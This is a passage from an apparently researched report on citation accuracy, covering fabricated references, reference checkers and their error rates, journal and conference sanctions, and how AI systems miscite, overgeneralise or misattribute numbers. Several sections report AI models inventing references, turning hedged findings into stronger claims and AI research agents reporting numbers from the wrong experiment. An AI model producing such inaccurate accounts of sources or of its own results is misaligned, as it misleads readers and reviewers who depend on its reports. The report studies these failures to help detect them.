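If authors post such a draft as a preprint, moderators may stop it. arXiv's moderators don't audit reference lists, but they reject poor manuscripts. Yin estimates that, by August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation.

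Yin's team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review and editing. This figure can't be combined with the arXiv figure because the two servers host different papers.

Journals stop many invented references by rejecting the manuscripts that contain them. Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers. When a journal accepts a manuscript, however, editors seldom clean up the reference list. A journal's standing gives limited reassurance. Yin's team found lower rates of invented references in the top tenth of biomedical journals and higher rates in the bottom tenth, but no clear pattern in between.

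Search engines index a paper's references once it is published. Yin's team found that the number of Google Scholar stub records that match no real publication has grown steeply since 2024, and a reader may take such a record as proof that the work exists.

Automatic checks can make the same mistake. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) describes three automated methods that accepted a reference to a survey on deploying language models, although the reference's arXiv identifier belonged to an unrelated paper. One method's evidence was a web page that merely repeated the title and authors. Even Yin's team accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so their count would miss a widely cited fake. Because each new citation makes an invented work look more real, a check has to find the work itself or a publisher's record of it, not just mentions of it.

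### What automatic checkers catch

Reference checkers extract each entry from a paper, search for it in databases and on the web, and flag entries that don't match. Tong and colleagues compared several checkers, including their own, CiteAnchor, on 3,356 references from real papers. Of these, 467 were fake, either because the work didn't exist or because important details were wrong. The results for GPTZero and for CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash come from CiteAudit's developers.

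| Checker | Fakes caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 5.2% |
| CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% | 4.2% |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 81% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna without search | 26% | 1.9% |

Fakes made up 14% of this test but are much rarer in published papers, where even a 1.9% false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. If 0.27% of references were fabricated, 100,000 references would include 270 fakes. CiteAnchor would catch about 220 of them but would also flag about 1,860 real references, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong. A paper with 50 references would get about one false alarm on average.

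GPTZero may wrongly flag fewer real references in actual use than in the test, where it flagged almost half of them. When it screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, it flagged only about 9,000, or 1.3%. The company may have used a stricter setting there, or the test may contain unusually difficult references.

Free tools did badly in a smaller test by Badalova and Mayr, who ran five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues built, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the 33 with problems.

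False alarms mostly involve works that databases cover poorly. ICLR's software flagged papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated. Several of the unclear cases in the *Nature* sample involved non-English regional journals. Denny and colleagues found database records in which an author's name was garbled because it contained an accented letter. Deleting every flagged reference from a systematic review would tend to remove small trials published outside English-language journals.

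Checkers can also help repair references. Tong and colleagues traced 252 of 423 fake references to a single real work each, and in 185 of those only the author names were wrong. When CiteAnchor proposed a source for one of the 252, it was right 95% of the time. Repairing a fake reference restores the link to the evidence instead of leaving the claim without a source, as deletion would.

### Sanctions, retractions and cases left alone

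Conferences have reacted most strictly. ICLR (2026) described its checks in March. Because the software that flagged references had a "significant false positive rate", at least three people looked at every paper it flagged. The organisers rejected each paper with a confirmed hallucination and let authors appeal. Naddaf and Quill report that about 1,000 manuscripts had flagged references and that the organisers declined to say how many they rejected.

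The organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language processing, ran their checks after peer review and removed more than 100 accepted papers. Authors who want to publish them must go through the normal resubmission process. According to GPTZero, which checks submissions to EMNLP, one unverifiable reference in a paper submitted there may lead to rejection and may bar all its authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences.

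NeurIPS was more lenient at first. GPTZero found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. According to *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the NeurIPS board held that a false reference did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook now states that hallucinated citations violate the conference's code of conduct. Tong and colleagues report that the 2026 conference used automated checks and passed flagged references to human reviewers, though their source is a Reddit thread.

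arXiv has also begun to act. Denny and colleagues mention a proposal for lengthy bans on authors who submit fabricated references, and the news site The Decoder reported in its coverage of the *Lancet* audit that first sanctions were in place.

Journals decide case by case how to handle fabricated references. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, said the journal rejects papers with inappropriate hallucinated references, even after initially accepting them. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain them, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the conclusions still stand. One editor at a Taylor & Francis journal rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

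Journals have also retracted or corrected published papers over problems with their references. A Springer Nature journal retracted an article on fertility in Hong Kong in December 2025, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted one in May 2026, and *PNAS* retracted the Copilot commentary on 6 July 2026. The *International Dental Journal* corrected a paper after a researcher noticed a garbled reference to his own work. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to warn a scholar that a hallucinated reference involved her work.

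These cases are exceptions. When Topaz's team did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works. That is about 2,765 papers. The team wants publishers to screen their back catalogues, and wants indexes to attach warnings to individual records.

People still disagree about whether a false reference amounts to misconduct. Naddaf and Quill describe an argument by the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini that it does when references serve as data, as in a literature review. A false reference in the introduction to a laboratory study may not affect the results, but an invented trial in a review of Drug D would add false evidence about the drug.

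### Have better models lowered the rate?

Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of links, ran a headline on 28 November suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". That is plausible for the best current models, which Queen and Zou found rarely invent references.

The published literature may take longer to improve. Yin's team saw no levelling off in fabricated references up to August 2025, although models with search and better reasoning were already available. Authors can keep using older or cheaper models, and paper mills have little reason to check their references. Journals also take about 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, according to the estimate Topaz's team used.

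The counts so far all end too early to settle the question. The *Lancet* audit ends in February 2026, and the data of Denny and colleagues end in April. Most papers submitted in autumn 2026 will appear in the first half of 2027, so the effect of the 2026 models on the literature will not be measurable until then.

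## Does the source support the claim?

A miscitation is a reference to a real work that does not support the claim it is attached to. A database lookup can't reveal one, because the work exists and the details of the reference may all be correct. Somebody has to read the source and compare it with the claim.

### What counts as support

A passage supports a claim when a reader who accepts the passage would have to accept the claim as worded. Support doesn't guarantee that the passage or the claim is true, and neither does a good custody record.

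The words "would have to" exclude passages that only make a claim more likely. The words "as worded" mean that the reader judges the printed sentence, whatever its writer intended. The reader may use ordinary background knowledge and simple arithmetic, such as turning a risk ratio of 0.85 into a relative reduction of 15%.

A source can support a claim to different degrees. Every claim in the table below cites the same passage from the meta-analysis of Drug D, which reports a risk ratio of 0.85 for death within 90 days among adults in intensive care.

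| Grade | A reader who accepts the passage | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | has to accept the whole claim | In trials among adults in intensive care, the risk of death within 90 days was about 15% lower, in relative terms, with Drug D |
| Partial support | has to accept part of the claim, or a weaker version of it | Drug D lowers 90-day mortality in intensive care and shortens hospital stays |
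| Contradiction | has to reject the claim | Patients in the trials died more often on Drug D |
| Mere relevance | can still doubt the claim | Many hospitals now use Drug D |

Each grade calls for a different repair. If the passage partly supports the claim, the writer can cut the sentence back to what the passage establishes. If the passage is only relevant, the writer needs another source. If it contradicts the claim, the writer's conclusion may be wrong.

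### Hard cases

A few words can decide whether a source fully or only partially supports a claim. If the meta-analysts write that Drug D "may reduce" mortality and a synthesis states that it "reduces" mortality, the passage supports only a weaker claim. An editor might cut "may" as padding, but the upper end of the confidence interval (0.74 to 0.98) is close to a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

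The source also only partly supports a claim that broadens the population, for example by changing "adults in intensive care" to "hospital patients". A reader could accept the whole meta-analysis and still doubt that the drug helps anyone on an ordinary ward. "Drug D lowers 90-day mortality by 15%" has the same fault because it names no population.

A study's methods can affect whether it fully supports the claim "Drug D reduces deaths". In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a difference in deaths is good evidence of an effect. If researchers instead find from past hospital records that patients on Drug D died less often, the reason may be that doctors gave it mainly to patients who were less ill. The records then support "patients who received Drug D died less often", and a writer who changes this to "Drug D reduces deaths" has restated an association as a cause.

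A synthesis can copy a number accurately but from the wrong row of a table. Suppose a meta-analysis reports a risk ratio of 0.79 for death within 28 days and 0.85 for death within 90 days, and the synthesis gives 0.79 as the 90-day figure. A search of the paper for "0.79" would find a match, even though the paper contradicts the claim.

Some claims need two sources to support them. For example, "Drug D prevents about three deaths per hundred patients in intensive care" relies on the risk ratio from the meta-analysis and on a second source showing that about 20 in 100 such patients die without the drug. Together the sources support the claim, provided the sentence cites both and the reader can follow the arithmetic. A checker that compares the sentence with one source at a time will wrongly reject both citations.

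Finally, some citations only illustrate a claim. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, give the example of a sentence saying that psychiatrists have long debated some topic, followed by references. Read strictly, the sentence needs a source showing that the debate has been long. In their earlier study, they accepted references that were just examples of the debate, and they concluded that most other researchers were similarly lenient.

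### How often human authors get it wrong

Medical researchers have been checking citations in their own field since at least 1985. They choose references from published articles, usually at random, and read the sources to see whether they support the articles' claims. When a source doesn't support the claim, they call it a quotation error, even if the article paraphrased the source.

Jergas and Baethge pooled 28 such studies, covering 7,321 references. They call an error major if the source does not agree with the claim at all. In one of the studies, raters counted an error as major if the reference contradicted the claim, failed to substantiate it or was irrelevant to it. Major errors therefore include both sources that contradict the claim and sources that are relevant but don't support it. Minor errors are inconsistencies that leave the claim's basic meaning intact, so they roughly correspond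 to partial support.

An early study gives examples of both major and minor errors. In a major error, some authors claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a minor one, others wrote of "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The 2015 analysis put the total quotation error rate at 25.4%, with 11.9% major and 11.5% minor errors. The same two researchers updated it in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which pooled 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations and found a total rate of 16.9%, with 8.0% major and 7.8% minor errors.

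The drop came from a change in how the error rate was calculated, so it isn't evidence that authors became more careful. Many of the studies divided errors by references, but an article cites its average reference about 1.6 times. An article that cites a trial three times and misrepresents it once has one error per reference but one error per three citations. For the 22 studies that gave only the number of references, the update used that average to estimate the number of citations. When Baethge and Jergas recounted the 28 older studies in the same way, the total error rate was 17.0%, and they found no trend over time. An earlier recalculation, *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, made a similar correction and estimated that 14.5% of cited assertions in original research articles were inaccurate.

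The true rate may be somewhat higher than 16.9%. The 24 studies that needed no such estimate averaged 21.5%, and the researchers think their figures are more likely too low than too high. Results vary so much between studies that a new study could plausibly produce a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

Human raters don't always agree with each other either. Agreement averaged 0.73 on Cohen's kappa in the seven studies that measured it, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One study in the 2015 analysis measured agreement on minor errors separately and found a kappa of only 0.26. Raters can usually agree that a source has nothing to do with a claim, but they often disagree about whether a small discrepancy matters.

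The total also includes the roughly 5% of quotations that cite a review when they should cite the original study. The review may still fully support the claim, so the 8.0% rate of major errors is the best human baseline for how often citations fail outright to support their claims. That is about four citations in an article with 50.

### How often AI systems get it wrong

A widely reported figure from August 2026 doesn't measure how often sources support claims. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) covers a preprint whose researchers had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Invented works made up 0.6% of the errors, and 77% were "misattributions". These were PubMed identifiers that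 led to an entirely different article, though Yesil Science presents them as real papers cited for claims they never made. A wrong identifier doesn't show whether the paper the model meant to cite supports the sentence.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured whether the sources that AI systems cite support their statements. In August 2025 they put 303 questions to nine public AI search and deep research systems. Software split each answer into statements and recorded the sources each statement cited. GPT-5 then judged, for each pair of statement and source, whether the source supported the statement, making roughly 80,000 judgements. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement.

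Among the deep research agents, OpenAI's GPT-5 agent scored highest, at 79.1%. You.com's scored 72.3%, Microsoft Copilot's 62.1% and Perplexity's 58.0%. The paper reports 50.3% for Google's Gemini agent in one place and 40.3% in another. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31.4%, so the same model can cite well or badly depending on the system around it.

The researchers also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported. It was 12.5% for the GPT-5 agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy. Its answers had about six citations each, of which three or four were accurate, but the 97.5% implies that its average answer had almost no supported relevant statements. For both figures to be right, most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that GPT-5 considered irrelevant to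 the question. Citation accuracy is probably the safer measure.

The GPT-5 agent's citations failed 21% of the time, compared with 8.0% for major errors and 16.9% for all errors in medical articles. Both figures measure whether a cited source supports the claim, but the comparison is otherwise rough. Over half of the questions came from a website about public controversies, and none of the answers was a journal article. GPT-5 judged one source at a time, so claims that needed two papers would have failed, and it gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so some minor errors probably counted as failures. These differences could account for the whole gap between the GPT-5 agent and human authors. They are less likely to do so for the other agents, which failed 28% to 50% of the time even on the more favourable Gemini figure. All of these figures are more than a year old, and current agents may do much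 better.

Ai2's literature system OpenScholar allows a fairer comparison because its developers had experts answer the same kind of questions. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenScholar* that its citation accuracy was on a par with the experts', though this doesn't mean that nearly all its citations were right. Their score combines recall and precision. Recall measures whether each sentence that needs a citation has citations that support it. Precision measures whether each citation supports its sentence and whether removing it would make a difference. On questions that required several papers, the combined score ranged from about 38 to 63 out of 100, depending on the version of the system and the subject. Because a redundant but accurate citation lowers the score, 100 minus the score is not an error rate and isn't comparable with the 16.9%.

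The same tests show how much the surrounding system matters. GPT-4o scored 22 to 36 when it received the retrieved passages with the question, and 38 to 52 with OpenScholar's full process, which adds rounds of feedback, further searches and a citation check. The peer-reviewed version of the OpenScholar paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Nature Asia, the system's answers were more helpful than those of experts about 50% to 70% of the time, but a helpful answer can still contain miscitations.

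*When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that SourceCheckup, which tested medical answers from language models, found that a valid link did not ensure that the source fully supported the claim, even when the models retrieved documents before writing. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, which found that citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences.

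Citation accuracy rates cover only existing citations, so they miss claims that should have had one. A system could score perfectly by citing only the claims it can most safely support. Baethge and Jergas point out that none of the 46 studies they reviewed measured missing citations in human writing. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists assessed an AI-written review of cross-education, in which training one limb also strengthens the other. They complained of miscitations throughout, but also of too few citations and of sentences with no reference.

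### Summaries that go further than the paper

Dropped hedges and widened populations are common enough that researchers have measured them separately. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models and compared them with the originals. They looked for three changes that widen a conclusion:

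- A statement about a specific or counted group becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense one, so "lowered" turns into "lowers".
- A finding becomes a recommendation, so "patients benefited from the therapy" turns into "doctors should recommend the therapy".

Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries. When the researchers explicitly asked it to avoid inaccuracies, 80 of its summaries did. Across the models, the request for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random, cut the odds by 76% compared with a common default. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

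This study is the source of the "nearly five times" comparison with human summaries that Moghaddam and Alipour cite. The figure is an odds ratio (4.85), and odds ratios can make differences look larger than percentages do. If 40% of human summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 76%, which is less than twice as many. The comparison is fair because the human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest written by experts, and covered the same articles under the same coding rules. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles.

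Some of these changes are harmless. Scientists often write "lowers" when they mean "lowered in our trial", and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such generalisations can be justified. They tested only whether a summary went further than its source. Any such step weakens support as defined here, but a reader would mind a change of tense far less than a new recommendation to doctors. The most common change was from a quantified statement to a claim about a whole category, which again widens the population. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, when newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so the problem may not shrink as models improve.

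### Real numbers in the wrong place

In October 2026 Alfaqeeh and colleagues published a study of numbers in papers written by AI research agents. The agents had taken part in *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which each of the nine had to run follow-up experiments to 15 recent scientific papers and write up the results. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed an integrity check by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's astra-6 agent passed on 11 of its 15, and six agents passed on none. Commentators tended to describe such failures as fabrication.

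To see what had gone wrong, the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They looked in each agent's files for a result that matched both the number and what the paper claimed it measured. About four in five of the numbers without such a match did appear in the files, but as the result of a different experiment, metric or run, or as a standard deviation where the paper reported a mean. The rest were not in the files.

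This is the wrong-row error on a large scale. The obvious check, searching the files for the reported value, accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. The agents were reporting their own experiments, so the one-in-five split may not hold for an agent that copies numbers from published papers. But that agent faces much the same difficulty, because a long results table contains many similar numbers and only its row and column labels distinguish them.

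The researchers built a checker that uses those labels. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number, then scores each match by how many words the entry's label shares with the text around the number in the paper. It repeats the process with ten decoys, false values close to the reported one. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if its score passes a threshold and beats the scores of all ten decoys.

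In one paper, for example, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, not a result, so the checker did not certify the value. A human had also labelled the value as coming from the wrong source.

Humans judged 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified (92%) to be correctly sourced. But it certified only 23% of all the numbers, and most of those it left uncertified were also correct. A certificate is therefore strong evidence that a number is correctly sourced, but a person should check the uncertified numbers before treating them as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised more of the correct numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

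### How automatic support checkers work

The simplest checkers pass a claim if it shares enough words with the source passage. This is a poor test of support, since "Drug D lowers mortality" and "Drug D does not lower mortality" are very similar by this measure.

Entailment models are closer to the definition of support. Developers train them on pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the model then estimates which label fits a new pair. These labels match full support, contradiction and mere relevance, but none matches partial support, so developers often split a claim into single facts. "Drug D lowers 90-day mortality and shortens hospital stays" becomes two claims, and the model can find that the source supports only one. These models usually work on short texts, so another program has to find the right passage first. If it picks the wrong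 one, a supported claim can look unsupported.

The third approach is to give a general language model the claim, the source and instructions, and ask for a verdict. Such judges can read long sources and explain their decisions. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared a GPT-5 judge's verdicts with human labels on 100 pairs and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate agreement. That may be enough to rank systems, but the judge's verdict on any single citation is weak evidence.

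The choice of judge also changes the results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions, using the same instructions but a different software setup. It ranked the groups of agents in the same order as GPT-6 Astra had, but passed twice as many submissions. An absolute figure such as "80% of citations are accurate" therefore depends on the judge as well as the system under test.

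Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested an AI agent as a support checker on 2,335 cases from three public collections of claims with human labels. For each claim, the agent read a packet of evidence, chose one of four relations between the evidence and the claim, and decided whether to send the claim back to its author. It chose the right relation 67.6% of the time. Two simpler word-based methods scored 36.7% and 38.3%, slightly worse than the 38.5% they would have scored by calling every claim supported.

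| Correct relation | Cases | Agent's answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | 900 | 67% |
| Contradicts | 622 | 81% |
| Missing evidence | 621 | 69% |
| Mixed evidence | 192 | 23% |

"Mixed evidence" covers packets that support one part of a claim but challenge another, and packets whose sources disagree. The hard cases above mostly fall in or near this category, where the agent was wrong three times out of four. It also did worse on climate claims (58.7%) than on scientific claims (85.3%). Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to broad climate claims that require combining several pieces of evidence.

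The agent was right about 80% of the time on the simpler question of whether a claim needs another look, which may be all an author cares about. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that needed attention, along with 295 of the 900 that didn't. It let 770 claims through, and 165 of them, about one in five, lacked full support.

As with the reference checkers, these proportions would change in ordinary use, where faults are rarer. Suppose that 17% of the citations in a draft are faulty, as in medical articles, and that the agent performs as it did in the test. Out of 1,000 citations, it would flag about 150 of the 170 faulty ones and about 270 sound ones. An author would have to check all 420, though nearly two-thirds would be fine. About 20 of the other 580, or 3.4%, would be faulty. The checker would therefore cut the author's reading by more than half and leave a much cleaner draft, but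 it couldn't replace the reading.

That estimate is probably optimistic. The three collections are public, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training. The agent also received the evidence directly, whereas a checker in real use has to find the right passage in a long paper.

Checking whether a reference leads to the right paper is much easier than checking whether that paper supports the claim. In the cardiology study that Yesil Science covers, a method based on a language model caught 60 of 62 faulty references and wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the sound ones. A product that advertises "97% accurate citation checking" may be checking only that references lead to the right papers.

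### What abstracts leave out

Many systems and checkers never see the whole paper. OpenScholar reads the full text of open-access papers but uses only the abstract when its web search finds one that isn't open access. The 85.3% that Chen and colleagues report for scientific claims also comes from abstracts, because the underlying collection, SciFact, pairs claims with abstracts. That figure measures how well the agent judged claims against a few paragraphs that someone had already selected.

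A checker that reads only the abstract can report missing evidence for a supported claim, or pass a claim that the full paper supports only partly. Suppose a synthesis states that Drug D did not help patients over 80, and cites the meta-analysis, which has this result in a subgroup table. The checker will not find the result, and an author who trusts it may delete a correct and useful sentence. The abstract may also state that Drug D "reduces mortality" while the discussion section warns that the result depends on two small trials. The checker will then miss this limitation and pass the claim.

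Abstracts also tend to be broad. Of the 200 that Peters and Chin-Yee used, 108 contained at least one of their three kinds of generalised conclusion, though only 20% of the medical abstracts did. If a model summarises a broad abstract faithfully, comparing the summary with the abstract will find nothing wrong. Only the methods and results sections would show whether the data justified the wording. They would also show which table row a number came from and whether the study was randomised, which determines whether a summary can say "reduces deaths" or only "died less often".

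A preprint can support a claim that the published article doesn't. The reviewers in *Peer-reviewed by human experts* found that 52 of the AI-written review's 62 citations led to open-access sources, at least two of which were preprints that differed meaningfully from the published articles. A verdict on support is therefore only useful if it records which version, and which part of it, the checker read.

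## Does the path reach the original evidence?

A claim can pass a support check even if the passage it cites only repeats a statement from another paper. A reader who follows the citation moves one step back along the path but does not reach any evidence.

### Evidence, repetition and independence

The primary evidence for a claim is the data that bear on it and the methods that produced those data. For the claim that Drug D lowers mortality, the primary evidence is the patient data from the twelve trials, which the trial articles first reported. The meta-analysis is a secondary source for the deaths in each trial, but it is the original source for the pooled risk ratio of 0.85 because that figure comes from its own calculations.

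Secondary citation means taking a study's result from an intermediary. A writer can do this openly, by citing a review for a trial's result, or covertly, by copying the review's reference to the trial without reading the trial. Covert citation falsifies the custody record because it implies that the writer read the trial.

Two sources are independent if they rest on different data, so that a fluke in one would not reappear in the other. Two papers about the same patients are not independent, even if they have different authors and journals.

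Every citation in a chain can be accurate even if the chain never reaches any data. Suppose an AI synthesis states that Drug D reduces lung inflammation and cites a 2025 review. The review makes the same statement and cites a 2021 review, which repeats it and cites a 2018 editorial. The editorial states it as fact without giving data. Each source fully supports the one that cites it, so a checker that tests one link at a time will pass all three links, although nobody measured inflammation.

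### How one belief spread through 242 papers

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the citations behind the belief that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 articles had presented the belief as likely or established.

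Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed for English-language papers that might mention the protein or two closely related molecules in connection with muscle disease. Of 766 candidates, 242 contained statements about these molecules in inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected these statements and their 675 citations, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A second researcher checked 17% of the papers, including every one with original data on the question. Greenberg then built a network of the papers, linked by their citations.

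Ten papers in the network had original data on whether the molecules were abnormally present in patients' muscle. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients, 28 of whom had no affected muscle fibres. The other seven patients had five or fewer affected fibres, in biopsy sections that typically contain thousands.

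Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Greenberg calls this pattern citation bias. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so authors seem to have avoided the findings rather than the researchers. Greenberg then simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical papers available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the network's authorities, the papers rated most influential by a calculation similar to those search engines use.

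The second pattern is amplification, in which a belief grows through citations to papers that have no data on it. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Paths multiply much faster than citations. For example, if ten papers cite a review that cites four data papers, 14 citations create 40 paths from the ten papers to the data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. By 2007, the critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. One review lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by a single research group, none of which reported original data on the belief, lay on 95%.

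Greenberg also found hypotheses that came to be stated as facts through citation alone. Twenty-seven papers, with 37 supporting citations, addressed the idea that beta amyloid accumulates before other damage appears. One of them stated this as fact, but the paper it cited had proposed only that the deposits "may represent early changes". Nine of the 37 citations were to papers that did not discuss the timing.

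These distortions also appeared in funded grant proposals. The US National Institutes of Health released nine that discussed the belief, and eight of them contained citation bias or unfounded claims of this kind.

Greenberg's study shows that the number of papers repeating a claim can be a poor guide to the amount of evidence behind it. The study examined only one belief, so it can't show how common such citation networks are, and it did not test whether the belief is true.

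### A false statement passed on

One of the six critical papers reported on five patients. Three had none of the protein in question, a precursor of beta amyloid, in their muscle fibres, and the other two had it in only a "few fibres". Three later papers cited these results as confirming the belief. One of them stated that the protein accumulated in patients' vacuolated fibres, which contain abnormal cavities, but the three patients who had such fibres all lacked the protein. Over the next ten years, the three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.

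A support check on the original three citations could have caught the error, but a check on later citations might have missed it, because an author who cited one of the three papers could have reported that paper faithfully.

Copying from intermediaries is hard to measure because it leaves little trace. Liu, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework*, looked for it in research on a class of cancer drugs. They compared sentences from different papers that cited the same source, and flagged pairs with very similar wording if the two papers also shared at least ten references but neither cited the other. They flagged 6,165 of about 2.1 million pairs, or 0.3%, and experts confirmed 85% of a sample of 100. Because the 0.3% is a share of pairs rather than of citations, the true frequency of copying is still unknown.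 They also cite a study of frequently cited biomedical papers in which about a fifth of inaccurate citations belonged to existing chains of error.

### Counting the same patients twice

Double counting means treating sources that share data as separate confirmations. Greenberg found a probable case in which two of the four supportive papers seemed to report mostly the same data without citing each other.

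Suppose one trial of Drug D has 1,000 patients in each group, and 170 die with the drug and 200 without it. The risk ratio is 0.17 / 0.20 = 0.85. Its uncertainty comes from the standard error of its logarithm:

√(1/170 − 1/1,000 + 1/200 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.094

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the logarithm of 0.85. Converted back into risk ratios, it runs from 0.71 to 1.02. Because the interval includes 1, the trial's result is compatible with no effect.

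Suppose the team publishes a second paper on the same patients, and a reviewer pools the two papers as if they were separate trials. Pooling two independent results of equal size divides the standard error by √2, and pooling three divides it by √3.

| What the reviewer pools | Apparent patients | Actual patients | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paper | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.71 to 1.02 |
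| Two papers on the same trial | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| Three papers on the same trial | 6,000 | 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.95 |

After one duplicate is added, the interval no longer includes 1, and the drug appears to work. The calculation is correct for independent trials, but the duplicate adds no new information about any patient.

Meta-analyses can overlap in the same way. If one pools twelve trials and another pools ten, and they share eight, a reader who treats them as independent will count 22 trials when there are only 14. With trials of equal size, the confidence interval would be about 20% narrower than it should be. Duplicates are harder to spot when several papers from one cohort report different outcomes or follow-up periods. The papers still share patients, so an unlucky imbalance between the groups affects them all.

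An AI synthesis can make the same mistake without doing any statistics, by writing that "several studies confirm" a result. None of the studies of AI systems discussed here measures how often this happens. A benchmark can also build in the error. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every document equal weight when calculating what a body of evidence supports, although its method allows an evaluator to adjust for duplicates.

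### Which papers AI systems choose

Models often favour papers that are already widely cited. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to write replacements with real references. The models generally chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works originally cited in the same kind of sentence. The gap was smaller when the sentence disagreed with the cited work, and for two models it reversed.

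The models were also less critical than human authors, disagreeing with or contrasting the cited work in 11% to 17% of cases, compared with 19% for the humans. Where the human sentence was critical, the model's replacement endorsed the cited work 12.5% to 31.1% of the time, while the opposite change happened in only 3.6% to 7.6% of cases. This resembles the bias Greenberg found. Giving GPT-5.1 web search made little difference. But the models saw only the neighbouring sentences and a few details about the paper, so they often couldn't have known what the author objected to. An agent that reads the sources may do better.

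Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tried to separate the effect of a paper's prestige on recommendations from the effect of its content. They asked eight models to pick the best of ten papers for each question, then swapped the venues, citation counts and author details of prestigious and obscure papers. The titles and abstracts stayed the same, yet 39.2% of recommendations changed. For GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was 22% to 27%. Some of these changes may be chance, because the models ran at their default settings, where the same prompt can produce different answers.

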